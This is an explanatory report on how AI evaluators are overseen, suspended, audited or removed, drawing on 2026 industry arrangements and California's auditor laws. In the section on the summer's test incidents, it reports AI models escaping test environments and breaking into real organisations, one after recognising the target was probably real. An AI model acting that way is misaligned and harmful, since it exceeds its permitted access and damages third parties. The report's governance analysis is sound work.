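# Who may suspend or audit an AI evaluator: independence and accountability arrangements

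## What it means to suspend or audit an evaluator

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests, audits or assesses an AI system or its developer's safety practices. In a typical test, the evaluator gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do in a field such as hacking or biology, and others look for undesirable behaviour such as lying. When an AI model does the judging, it is an automated evaluator, but the people who run it are still the evaluators.

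Developers already use evaluators' findings when deciding whether to release a model, and a few legislatures have begun to require them. Someone must therefore be able to check an evaluator's competence and conduct, and stop its work if necessary, without gaining control over its findings.

### Evaluators and the weight of their findings

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable models. Among the non-profits, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Philanthropists and AI companies fund most of the private organisations.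 Commercial firms are also entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

Most evaluation findings are still only advice. A developer that learns its model is good at hacking may disclose the problem, postpone the release or train the model to refuse certain requests, but nobody outside the company can force it to. Publication gives a finding more weight because customers, journalists and governments can then react to it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described some evaluators that post full reports on their own websites, while other results appear only as a few lines in a system card, the document a company issues with a new model.

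The law can give an evaluator's findings a third degree of weight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois statute that requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, and a Connecticut pilot under which a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil case. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accept external evaluation, provided they can find a qualified assessor. As findings carry greater consequences for a company, the public has more reason to want the evaluator checked, and the company has more to gain from replacing the evaluator.

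### The separate powers

Suppose a developer hires a non-profit called Larkfield to test whether the developer's models help with cyberattacks. An overseer is anyone with power over Larkfield's appointment, standing or removal. Overseers can hold different powers, which people often fail to distinguish when they argue about "accountability".

Operational control is power over the daily work: assignments, budget, staff, access and deadlines. The developer uses this control when it cuts Larkfield's testing time from four weeks to one. In a real case, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but received four, NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

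A merits review is a check on whether a particular finding was correct. For example, Larkfield, an evaluator, reports that a model can break into a bank's network unaided, the developer disputes this, and a second team repeats the test. The result does not affect Larkfield's standing, because competent evaluators are sometimes wrong. Kalkar and colleagues propose panels for such disputes, made up of evaluators who took no part in the original work.

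Quality review is a periodic inspection of past work, and it doesn't require a complaint. An inspector randomly picks five of Larkfield's forty reports from last year and checks whether the test logs support their conclusions.

In a fitness review, the overseer checks whether the evaluator is able and qualified to do the job, even if nobody has done anything wrong. For example, if Larkfield's only two network-security specialists resigned, the overseer would ask whether the remaining staff could still test for cyberattacks.

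A conduct review examines whether the evaluator broke a rule, for instance on confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Larkfield's lead tester turns out to own shares in the developer, which breaches the conflict-of-interest rule even if her tests are faultless.

Interim suspension temporarily stops an evaluator's work before any finding of unfitness or misconduct. For example, the overseer bars the lead tester from the developer's systems for thirty days while the inquiry into the shares runs. The power exists because some risks cannot wait for a hearing, but this also makes it easy to abuse, since the evaluator is harmed before the evidence is available.

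Removal ends the evaluator's appointment or standing. The inquiry finds that Larkfield knew about the shares and concealed them, and the overseer strikes it off the list of approved evaluators. Larkfield's authority may rest on designation, which is an official decision that an organisation may carry out a defined kind of assessment. In that case, removal means revoking the designation. Several American states and bills would designate or license evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

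A developer can also stop Larkfield's work without using any formal power, by letting its login expire and no longer answering its emails. This is de facto suspension. The work ends because access, assignments or money end, and Larkfield has no decision to appeal. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, explain why evaluators are so exposed to it. They separate design authority (who decides what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs). In a joint international exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran the models. Across twelve African projects and three international exercises, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority never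 had more than partial independence. The sample is small and the coding is the researchers' own, but one of their coding rules is useful anywhere. It classifies a resource by whether the provider can withdraw it at will, so a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own and a provider's computing credits count as only partly its own.

These powers are connected. Under the scheme of Kalkar and colleagues, a quality review ends in one of three grades (accepted, accepted with corrections, materially deficient), and serious or repeated deficiencies pause new assignments and open a review of the evaluator's designation. Each step is a separate decision based on separate evidence. Problems start when someone uses one power in place of another. For example, a developer that loses on the merits can ask for an inquiry into Larkfield's fitness, or skip the inquiry and shorten the next deadline.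 The line between judging a finding and judging the evaluator's fitness is not always clear, because a mistake that is weak evidence of unfitness on its own becomes much stronger evidence when the evaluator makes it ten times.

### Two opposite failures

An evaluator may lose its expertise, grow close to the companies it tests or use testing to advance its own views of AI, and the public has no remedy if nobody can remove it. The argument for a removal power is old in American constitutional law, and the Supreme Court recently accepted it. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported a 6–3 ruling in June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that upheld the President's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commissioner without cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent supporting for-cause protection, the rule that an official may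 lose office only for listed reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In an opinion quoted by Ballotpedia, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the President's power stay accountable to him only while he can remove them, and that he in turn answers to the people.

That reasoning supports giving someone the power to remove an evaluator, but not giving that power to the developer, who is not accountable to any electorate and is the subject of the evaluator's report.

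The other failure is an evaluator who can lose the job over an unwelcome finding. The formal grounds for removal matter less here than they seem to. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned the Comptroller General, the federal government's chief auditor, to whom a deficit-reduction law had given a role in automatic spending cuts. The President nominated him, but Congress could remove him by joint resolution for disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. Defenders of the law argued that the removal clause raised no issue until Congress used it, but the majority disagreed. It reasoned that an officer's presumed desire to keep his post by pleasing whoever can remove him creates what the lower court had called a "here-and-now subservience".

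Justice White, dissenting, pointed out that removal required a listed cause and a hearing, that courts could presumably review it, and that Congress was unlikely to do it in practice. The majority replied that words like "inefficiency" were broad enough to cover almost any displeasure, and that independence could not depend on whether the auditor was on good terms with Congress. The majority has the stronger argument about threats, since even a small chance of removal weighs on someone who could lose a career. White's point is still relevant because the likelihood of removal matters, and procedures that make removal slower and harder to justify reduce that likelihood.

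The case concerned the separation of powers, and its account of the auditor's motives is inferred from incentives rather than measured. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of incentives in an experiment with environmental auditors in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Under reformed incentives, they reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. AI evaluations are harder to check than factory emissions, so the effect may differ in size, but its direction is probably the same.

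The two failures largely occur together for AI evaluators. A developer can stop using a rigorous evaluator when any contract ends. A careless evaluator that suits the developer can keep working, because the bodies that would accredit evaluators or withdraw their credentials barely exist yet.

### What candour costs

The threat of losing a contract can influence an evaluator even when nobody carries it out. In a hypothetical case, a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and the contract has four years left, so $8 million is still to come. The evaluator has a 10% chance of losing the contract after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an adverse one.

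Expected cost of candour = (chance of loss after an adverse report − chance of loss after a favourable report) × fees still to come

= (0.5 − 0.1) × $8 million = 0.4 × $8 million = $3.2 million

The evaluator bears this cost when it writes the report, before the developer has said or done anything. Half the time the developer will continue the contract, and an observer who counts dismissals will see nothing wrong. The calculation is crude. It assumes that the evaluator loses the whole contract at once, and it ignores the expense of doing the work and the damage to the evaluator's reputation if a soft report later proves false. That damage could exceed $3.2 million for an evaluator with many clients, but probably not for one with a single large client.

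If an independent body assigns the work, the developer's annoyance no longer affects who gets the next job, so the chance of loss after an adverse report falls back to 10%. The first term becomes 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and the cost of candour is zero, although the $8 million is still at stake and may still come from the developer. If instead an industry fund pays the fees but the developer still picks the evaluator, both terms keep their original values. The power to pick mattered in the rating of mortgage securities before 2008, when, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that a separate fund administrator choose, assign and pay evaluators, with no seat for companies or evaluators in its governance.

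Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues describe the same implicit pressure across the field, since access to the next model depends on the developer's goodwill. If a body assigned evaluators but could not compel developers to give them access, this pressure would remain.

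### Who reviews the reviewer

Whoever takes over a power from the developer may misuse it. Suppose the new assigning body dislikes controversy, and an adverse report raises an evaluator's chance of losing future work from 10% to 15%. With the same $8 million at stake, the report raises the evaluator's expected loss by $400,000. That is much less than $3.2 million, but the assigning body now needs its own overseer, and so does that overseer, which is known as the regress problem.

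Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI evaluators hold a professional certificate, that another body accredit the certifier, and that a publicly accountable authority approve the fund's budget. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke credentials. To protect it from capture, they would have government approve its standards, let several governments appoint and remove board members, and fill many board seats with people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

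Every reviewer could in turn need a reviewer, and no arrangement of this kind logically ends that regress. Roberts proposes ending it with the voters, which works only if the chain of command is short enough for them to see who did what. Reviewers could also check one another's work, for instance by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In practice, the chain can stop at a reviewer who gains nothing from the finding and has to give reasons that others can read.

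Five questions make such arrangements comparable, whether the person under review is an AI evaluator, a judge, an inspector or an accountant:

1. Who assigns the work?
2. Who rates the evaluator?
3. Who can stop the work at once?
4. Who decides that the evaluator is unfit?
5. Who reviews that decision?

In the hypothetical $2 million contract, the developer is the answer to the first three questions. It is the answer to the second because the only rating the evaluator receives is whether its contract is renewed. The fourth and fifth questions have no answer, and the developer doesn't need one because it can let the contract lapse without declaring the evaluator unfit.

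## AI companies and their outside evaluators in 2026

Larkfield is fictional, but developers held the same powers over real evaluators in 2026, and from July onwards they publicly used several of those powers.

### The summer's test incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. OpenAI controlled how long the team could spend on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), it allowed two days at first and two more visits later, six days in all. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.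 One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more time, the investigators could probably have read more of the material themselves.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. According to Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. On 27 July it began notifying those organisations and told Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the models had been using. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left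 the environment connected. Anthropic said that neither company had known this, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The earliest incident dated from April, so at least one failure went unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic stopped the work, investigated it and published the result. No outside body is known to have had a say in the halt or in when testing could resume. Anthropic was reasonable to stop at once, since the tests were reaching strangers' computers. For Irregular, the halt had the effect of an interim suspension, because it came before anyone had established who had made the mistake.

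Anthropic sells the models, so it had a stake in how the incidents were explained. It described them as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the models had acted on false information about their surroundings and had no aims of their own. But in the most serious incident, the model recognised that its target was probably real and carried on, which counts against that explanation. In some runs, it carried on because it reasoned that the target must still be part of the exercise.

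The episode ended with no finding for or against Irregular. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promised stricter checks on its partners' infrastructure. But a developer thinking of hiring Irregular still cannot learn whether Irregular's staff, Anthropic's staff or both should have caught the open connection. A fitness review would have examined that question, but nobody was responsible for holding one. By 10 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access, which it had again discovered on its own, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

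### Pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed that outsiders verify the slowdown by working inside the companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* sets out his terms. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, promising "employee-like access".

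Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected to the redaction right, telling Krywko that a company which reserves it in its first proposal has "already lost the game". He also argued that auditors most need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he thought that desks, badges and Friday drinks would make auditors friends with the staff and hesitant to criticise them. The lawyer Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". These criticisms are in tension, because an evaluator that keeps away from employees to avoid capture loses what Chiodo considers the most useful form of access.

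Anthropic made its first arrangement within days, engaging staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to CNBC (2026), it said the work was too urgent to wait for a settled funding system and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. An adverse report could cost Accenture its income from that sales partnership as well as its evaluation fee.

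Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to pay for their own pilots but would still depend on the company for access.

The federal government endorsed outside evaluation without supplying rules for it. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. It says companies would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC noted that the politicians and companies backing the idea had not settled who would pay evaluators, what access evaluators would have or to whom they would report. A company can apparently meet the auditor clause with an evaluator that it selects, pays and may decline to hire again. Two California laws on auditors and verification bodies, signed the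 same month, were a step towards firmer rules, but they did not govern the arrangements that followed in the autumn.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

Eleven days before the accord, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published its own terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's five conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, retaliation and access. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

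The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They say no AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture's sales partnership is hard to reconcile with the limit on other business. A company may still pay for the evaluation, and these limits do not stop it from choosing the evaluator. To address the problem of choice, the signatories want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

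The transparency condition would let evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and contract terms. They could speak to the company's board without going through management. A company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also ask for access to the same systems, data and premises that senior employees use for comparable risk work, and for candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

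The letter comes closest to limiting the power to stop an evaluator's work in its condition on retaliation. The signatories say companies should not punish an evaluator for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. They want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to be able to trust that their funding will continue after a critical report. They name no body to enforce these conditions, which they acknowledge still need to be "standardized, codified, and enforced".

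The letter offers AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard, as an example of suitable terms. Evaluators wrote much of it. SecureBio helped develop it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR's staff also contributed. Section 2.2, on control, contains only the statement that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist includes specific questions about employment and shareholdings.

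SecureBio has published its own practices under the standard, which show how these clauses apply to a real assessment:

- **Funding.** It sometimes asks a company to cover its costs, never accepts money that depends on the result, and discloses in each report whether it took any.
- **Interference.** It chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. The developer reads the report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but has no authority to remove unfavourable results.
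- **Redaction.** If it withholds something, it tells readers whether the gap materially affects its conclusions.
- **Access.** It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and reports publicly if its access was too limited to judge the risk.

The last of these practices relies on publicity. SecureBio disclosed that its test of OpenAI's Astra model had been shortened by a day. The disclosure did not restore the lost day, but it lets readers give the result less weight and may embarrass OpenAI into allowing more time next year.

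### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

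The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The two accounts may be compatible. The employees may have told evaluators things that the policy forbade them to share, in which case both sides are describing the same conduct and disagree about whether the policy should have covered it. No independent body has published a finding that settles the matter.

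The effect on evaluators depends less on OpenAI's motive than on what its remaining staff believe. Evaluators usually learn from employees whether a safety test was rushed, and an employee who fears dismissal will probably keep quiet or refer the question to a manager. The Forum's letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators, so a company could comply fully and still discipline employees who talked to them.

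### What evaluators could see and publish

METR's next major report criticised Anthropic, the company that had invited it to carry out the evaluation. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with employees, and published it on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. They also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

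Anthropic allowed that criticism to appear but redacted much of the evidence for METR's conclusions, using its right to redact any non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR disclosed that the redactions covered most of the evidence it considered most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and had made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said it had done so because the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He added that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had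 promised.

Both of McCandlish's reasons fit categories that the Forum's signatories would accept, intellectual property and public safety. But a right over all non-public information is far broader than those categories, and the company decides for itself when to use it. The redactions also make a merits review very difficult, because a second evaluator who doubted METR's estimate could not repeat the analysis without asking Anthropic for the same data.

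OpenAI's contracts followed on 16 November, when the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would be its first embedded assessors. It counted the agreements towards its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted. The terms differ considerably between assessors.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Main published terms |
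|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI selects which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
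| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers approved in advance; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that the company often also approves each member of the assessor's team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other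 employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under these restrictions, assessors have far less than employee-like access, since an employee can talk to a colleague without asking anyone's permission. The restrictions have some justification, because an assessor with unrestricted access to the company could pass trade secrets to its competitors. But that risk is a better reason for confidentiality rules than for a list of approved conversations, since an assessor bound to secrecy can hear a junior engineer's complaint without disclosing trade secrets.

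Apollo's terms for publication are more favourable than its terms for access. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for information from employees is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain what it leaves uncertain, so readers would know that a question remained open but not that it concerned a skipped check.

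The published accounts of the four agreements contain no terms for ending an assessment early. Because engagements can be as short as six weeks, OpenAI would seldom need to end one. It could let the agreement expire, which would have the same effect as a suspension. Transluce and OpenAI have said they intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next, and METR is in a similar position with its second assessment. This dependence can matter even if neither evaluator changes a finding, because an evaluator can also protect the relationship by choosing a less awkward question.

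### Objections to the Forum's standard

The most detailed criticism of the evaluators themselves was *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), by a researcher outside the Forum. It traced links between AI companies, philanthropists and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Bak-Coleman applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details. He thinks many would, as they would if oil companies' investors paid for a group that monitored oil companies.

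People involved with the Forum responded by referring Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard, which he criticized in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). His first criticism concerns employment. The standard's checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. His strongest example is METR's November assessment, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.

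He cites METR's own disclosures for those job talks, which weakens the charge of concealment. Section 2.4 contains a general duty to disclose conflicts, and METR seems to have reported something that the narrower question would have missed. But a standard should also work for evaluators who are less forthcoming. Looser rules can be defended on the grounds that the field is tiny. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. This is a good reason not to ban former employees, but it hardly counts against asking about past employment, because extending the question to the past four years and to pending offers would exclude nobody.

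Bak-Coleman found a similar gap in the rule on control, which covers the company under evaluation but not its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI on that ground.

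Bak-Coleman's objection about donors is harder to assess. He argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors matter more as they replace company money. CNBC reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. A donor with shares in a developer could lose money from a damaging report, and readers would want to know about those shares. However, Bak-Coleman documents only connections, and no case in which a donor changed a finding. METR's criticism of Anthropic, published weeks before the company's planned stock market debut, is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because investors may have been pleased to read that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before.

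The objection about future access is the most serious, because better disclosure cannot resolve it as long as the company decides whom to admit. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that a critical report will mean no further invitations. The Forum's letter provides for continued funding after such a report, but not for continued access.

Bak-Coleman had no obvious place to file his complaint and published it on his own blog. The Forum's letter contains no procedure for complaints against an evaluator. Neither his account of AEF-1 nor SecureBio's mentions one, and evaluators complete the checklist about themselves. Companies with a legitimate grievance are also affected, because the letter protects evaluators who use "reasonable evaluation methods" but does not specify who decides whether a method was reasonable. If a careless evaluator left another test environment open to the internet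 and the model broke into an organisation's systems, the developer could drop the evaluator without giving reasons, but the organisation would have no evaluators' body to ask for an inquiry.

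## California's auditor registry and the American licensing bills

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and lets a state agency investigate them and remove them from it. From 2029, anyone who suspects a registered auditor of misconduct can report it to the state. SB 813 requires the same agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) and to decide how it might suspend them. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

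California regulated AI auditors before requiring AI audits because repeated attempts to require audits had failed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), several earlier bills had included requirements for independent audits of AI systems, but by July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that no professional framework held AI auditors accountable for negligence or misconduct. The committee's analyst concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they must follow and how they are held accountable.

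### Who has to register

The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), makes the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, responsible for the auditor registry. The agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer hires Larkfield to check that the developer is following its published safety framework, which California law requires large developers to do, Larkfield must register. If the developer hires Larkfield to find out whether a model can break into a bank's network, Larkfield probably doesn't have to register, because that test measures the model and not the company's compliance. Much of the work that OpenAI's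 embedded assessors agreed to in November is more like the second job. If a badly built test environment led to a break-in at an organisation, the evaluator might therefore have broken no rule the agency can enforce.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, the laws under which it audits, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. The agency charges an annual fee, issues a number and publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires no examination or minimum experience and gives no grounds for rejecting an applicant. Applicants do not have to disclose discipline by another state.

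Auditors face stricter duties once registered. An auditor may not accept an audit if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee alone does not count. It may not audit controls that it designed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody on the team may seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit. The team must also have the skills the audit needs.

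Bak-Coleman criticised a METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. The ban would have applied to those talks if METR's assessment had been a covered audit. But the ban lifts when the audit ends. Earlier versions reproduced by CalMatters also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor can now wait until the report is signed before seeking a job with the client, and may soften the report in the hope of an offer as much as they would during open negotiations.

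### Investigation and removal

AB 1405 does not provide for quality review. The auditor gives its report to the client and keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years, but it does not have to publish the report or send it to the state. The agency "may investigate" reports of alleged violations, so its oversight normally begins with a complaint.

The client and the auditor's own staff are best placed to complain, but a client has reason to complain only about a harsh audit. That leaves the staff to report a lenient one. The law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It gives no such protection to the client's employees, so people in the position of those whom OpenAI dismissed in October would have to rely on other laws.

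Members of the public may file complaints about an auditor, but complaints are not on the list of information that the agency must publish. The agency must keep each complaint for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. This spares Larkfield the damage of an unfounded accusation from an angry developer, but a prospective client could hire Larkfield without learning that nine people had complained about it.

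Any violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice of the reasons and "a reasonable opportunity to cure or contest the removal". If the agency told Larkfield that one of its team members had left the client only eight months earlier, Larkfield could dispute the dates or offer to repeat the audit with someone else.

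The law leaves the agency to decide whether Larkfield gets an oral hearing, who makes the decision, what standard of proof applies and whether Larkfield can appeal within the agency. Regulations could settle these points, and they would have to go through the state's ordinary rule-making procedure. Under general California law, Larkfield could probably ask a court to review its removal. The right to notice covers only removal, so the agency can refer an auditor to the Attorney General without hearing from it first.

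AB 1405 has no interim suspension, so Larkfield could keep auditing while it contested the case. This protects Larkfield from a developer that files a complaint to get rid of it, but it protects clients poorly if the allegation is that Larkfield has been passing their trade secrets to a competitor. The agency also has no express penalty short of removal, such as a fine or a suspension for a fixed period. Removal shuts a firm out of the state's whole market for compliance audits, since unregistered auditors may not work. Because its only formal penalty is so severe, the agency will probably use it rarely, especially while there are few auditors to replace the one it removes.

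The law also uses the same procedure for unfitness and misconduct. An auditor commits a violation if its team lacks the right skills, just as it would by concealing a conflict of interest. The chance to "cure" a violation suits a lack of skills, since Larkfield can hire a specialist. It is harder to see how an auditor would cure a concealed conflict once the client has relied on the report.

### The separate route for accountants

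Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but they mostly follow their own profession's rules. If they comply with California's accountancy law and the professional and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, AB 1405 deems them to have met its requirements for independence, competence and the contents of the audit report. (The official summary describes the provision on report contents as an exemption from reporting information to the agency, but the operative clause concerns the report to the client.) They are also exempt from any further professional standards the agency adopts, so an accounting firm and a non-profit doing identical audits could be working under different rules.

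Accountants are also disciplined separately. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it notifies the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the profession. The Board investigates under its existing procedures and reports its findings and any action it has taken to the agency.

Oddly, the agency reaches its determination before the Board investigates, and it is unclear what happens if they disagree. The clause making a violation a ground for removal has no exception for accountants, so the agency could arguably remove a firm from the registry after the Board had cleared it. Accountants do benefit from the Board's established disciplinary procedures, whereas non-profit evaluators will have no such procedures until the Government Operations Agency writes them. But the Board's experience is with accountants, and a complaint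 that an auditor misunderstood how a model works would be new to it.

### Designation and suspension under SB 813

An IVO under SB 813 is an auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, a year before the registry opens, the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists six matters that the procedures must consider:

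- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

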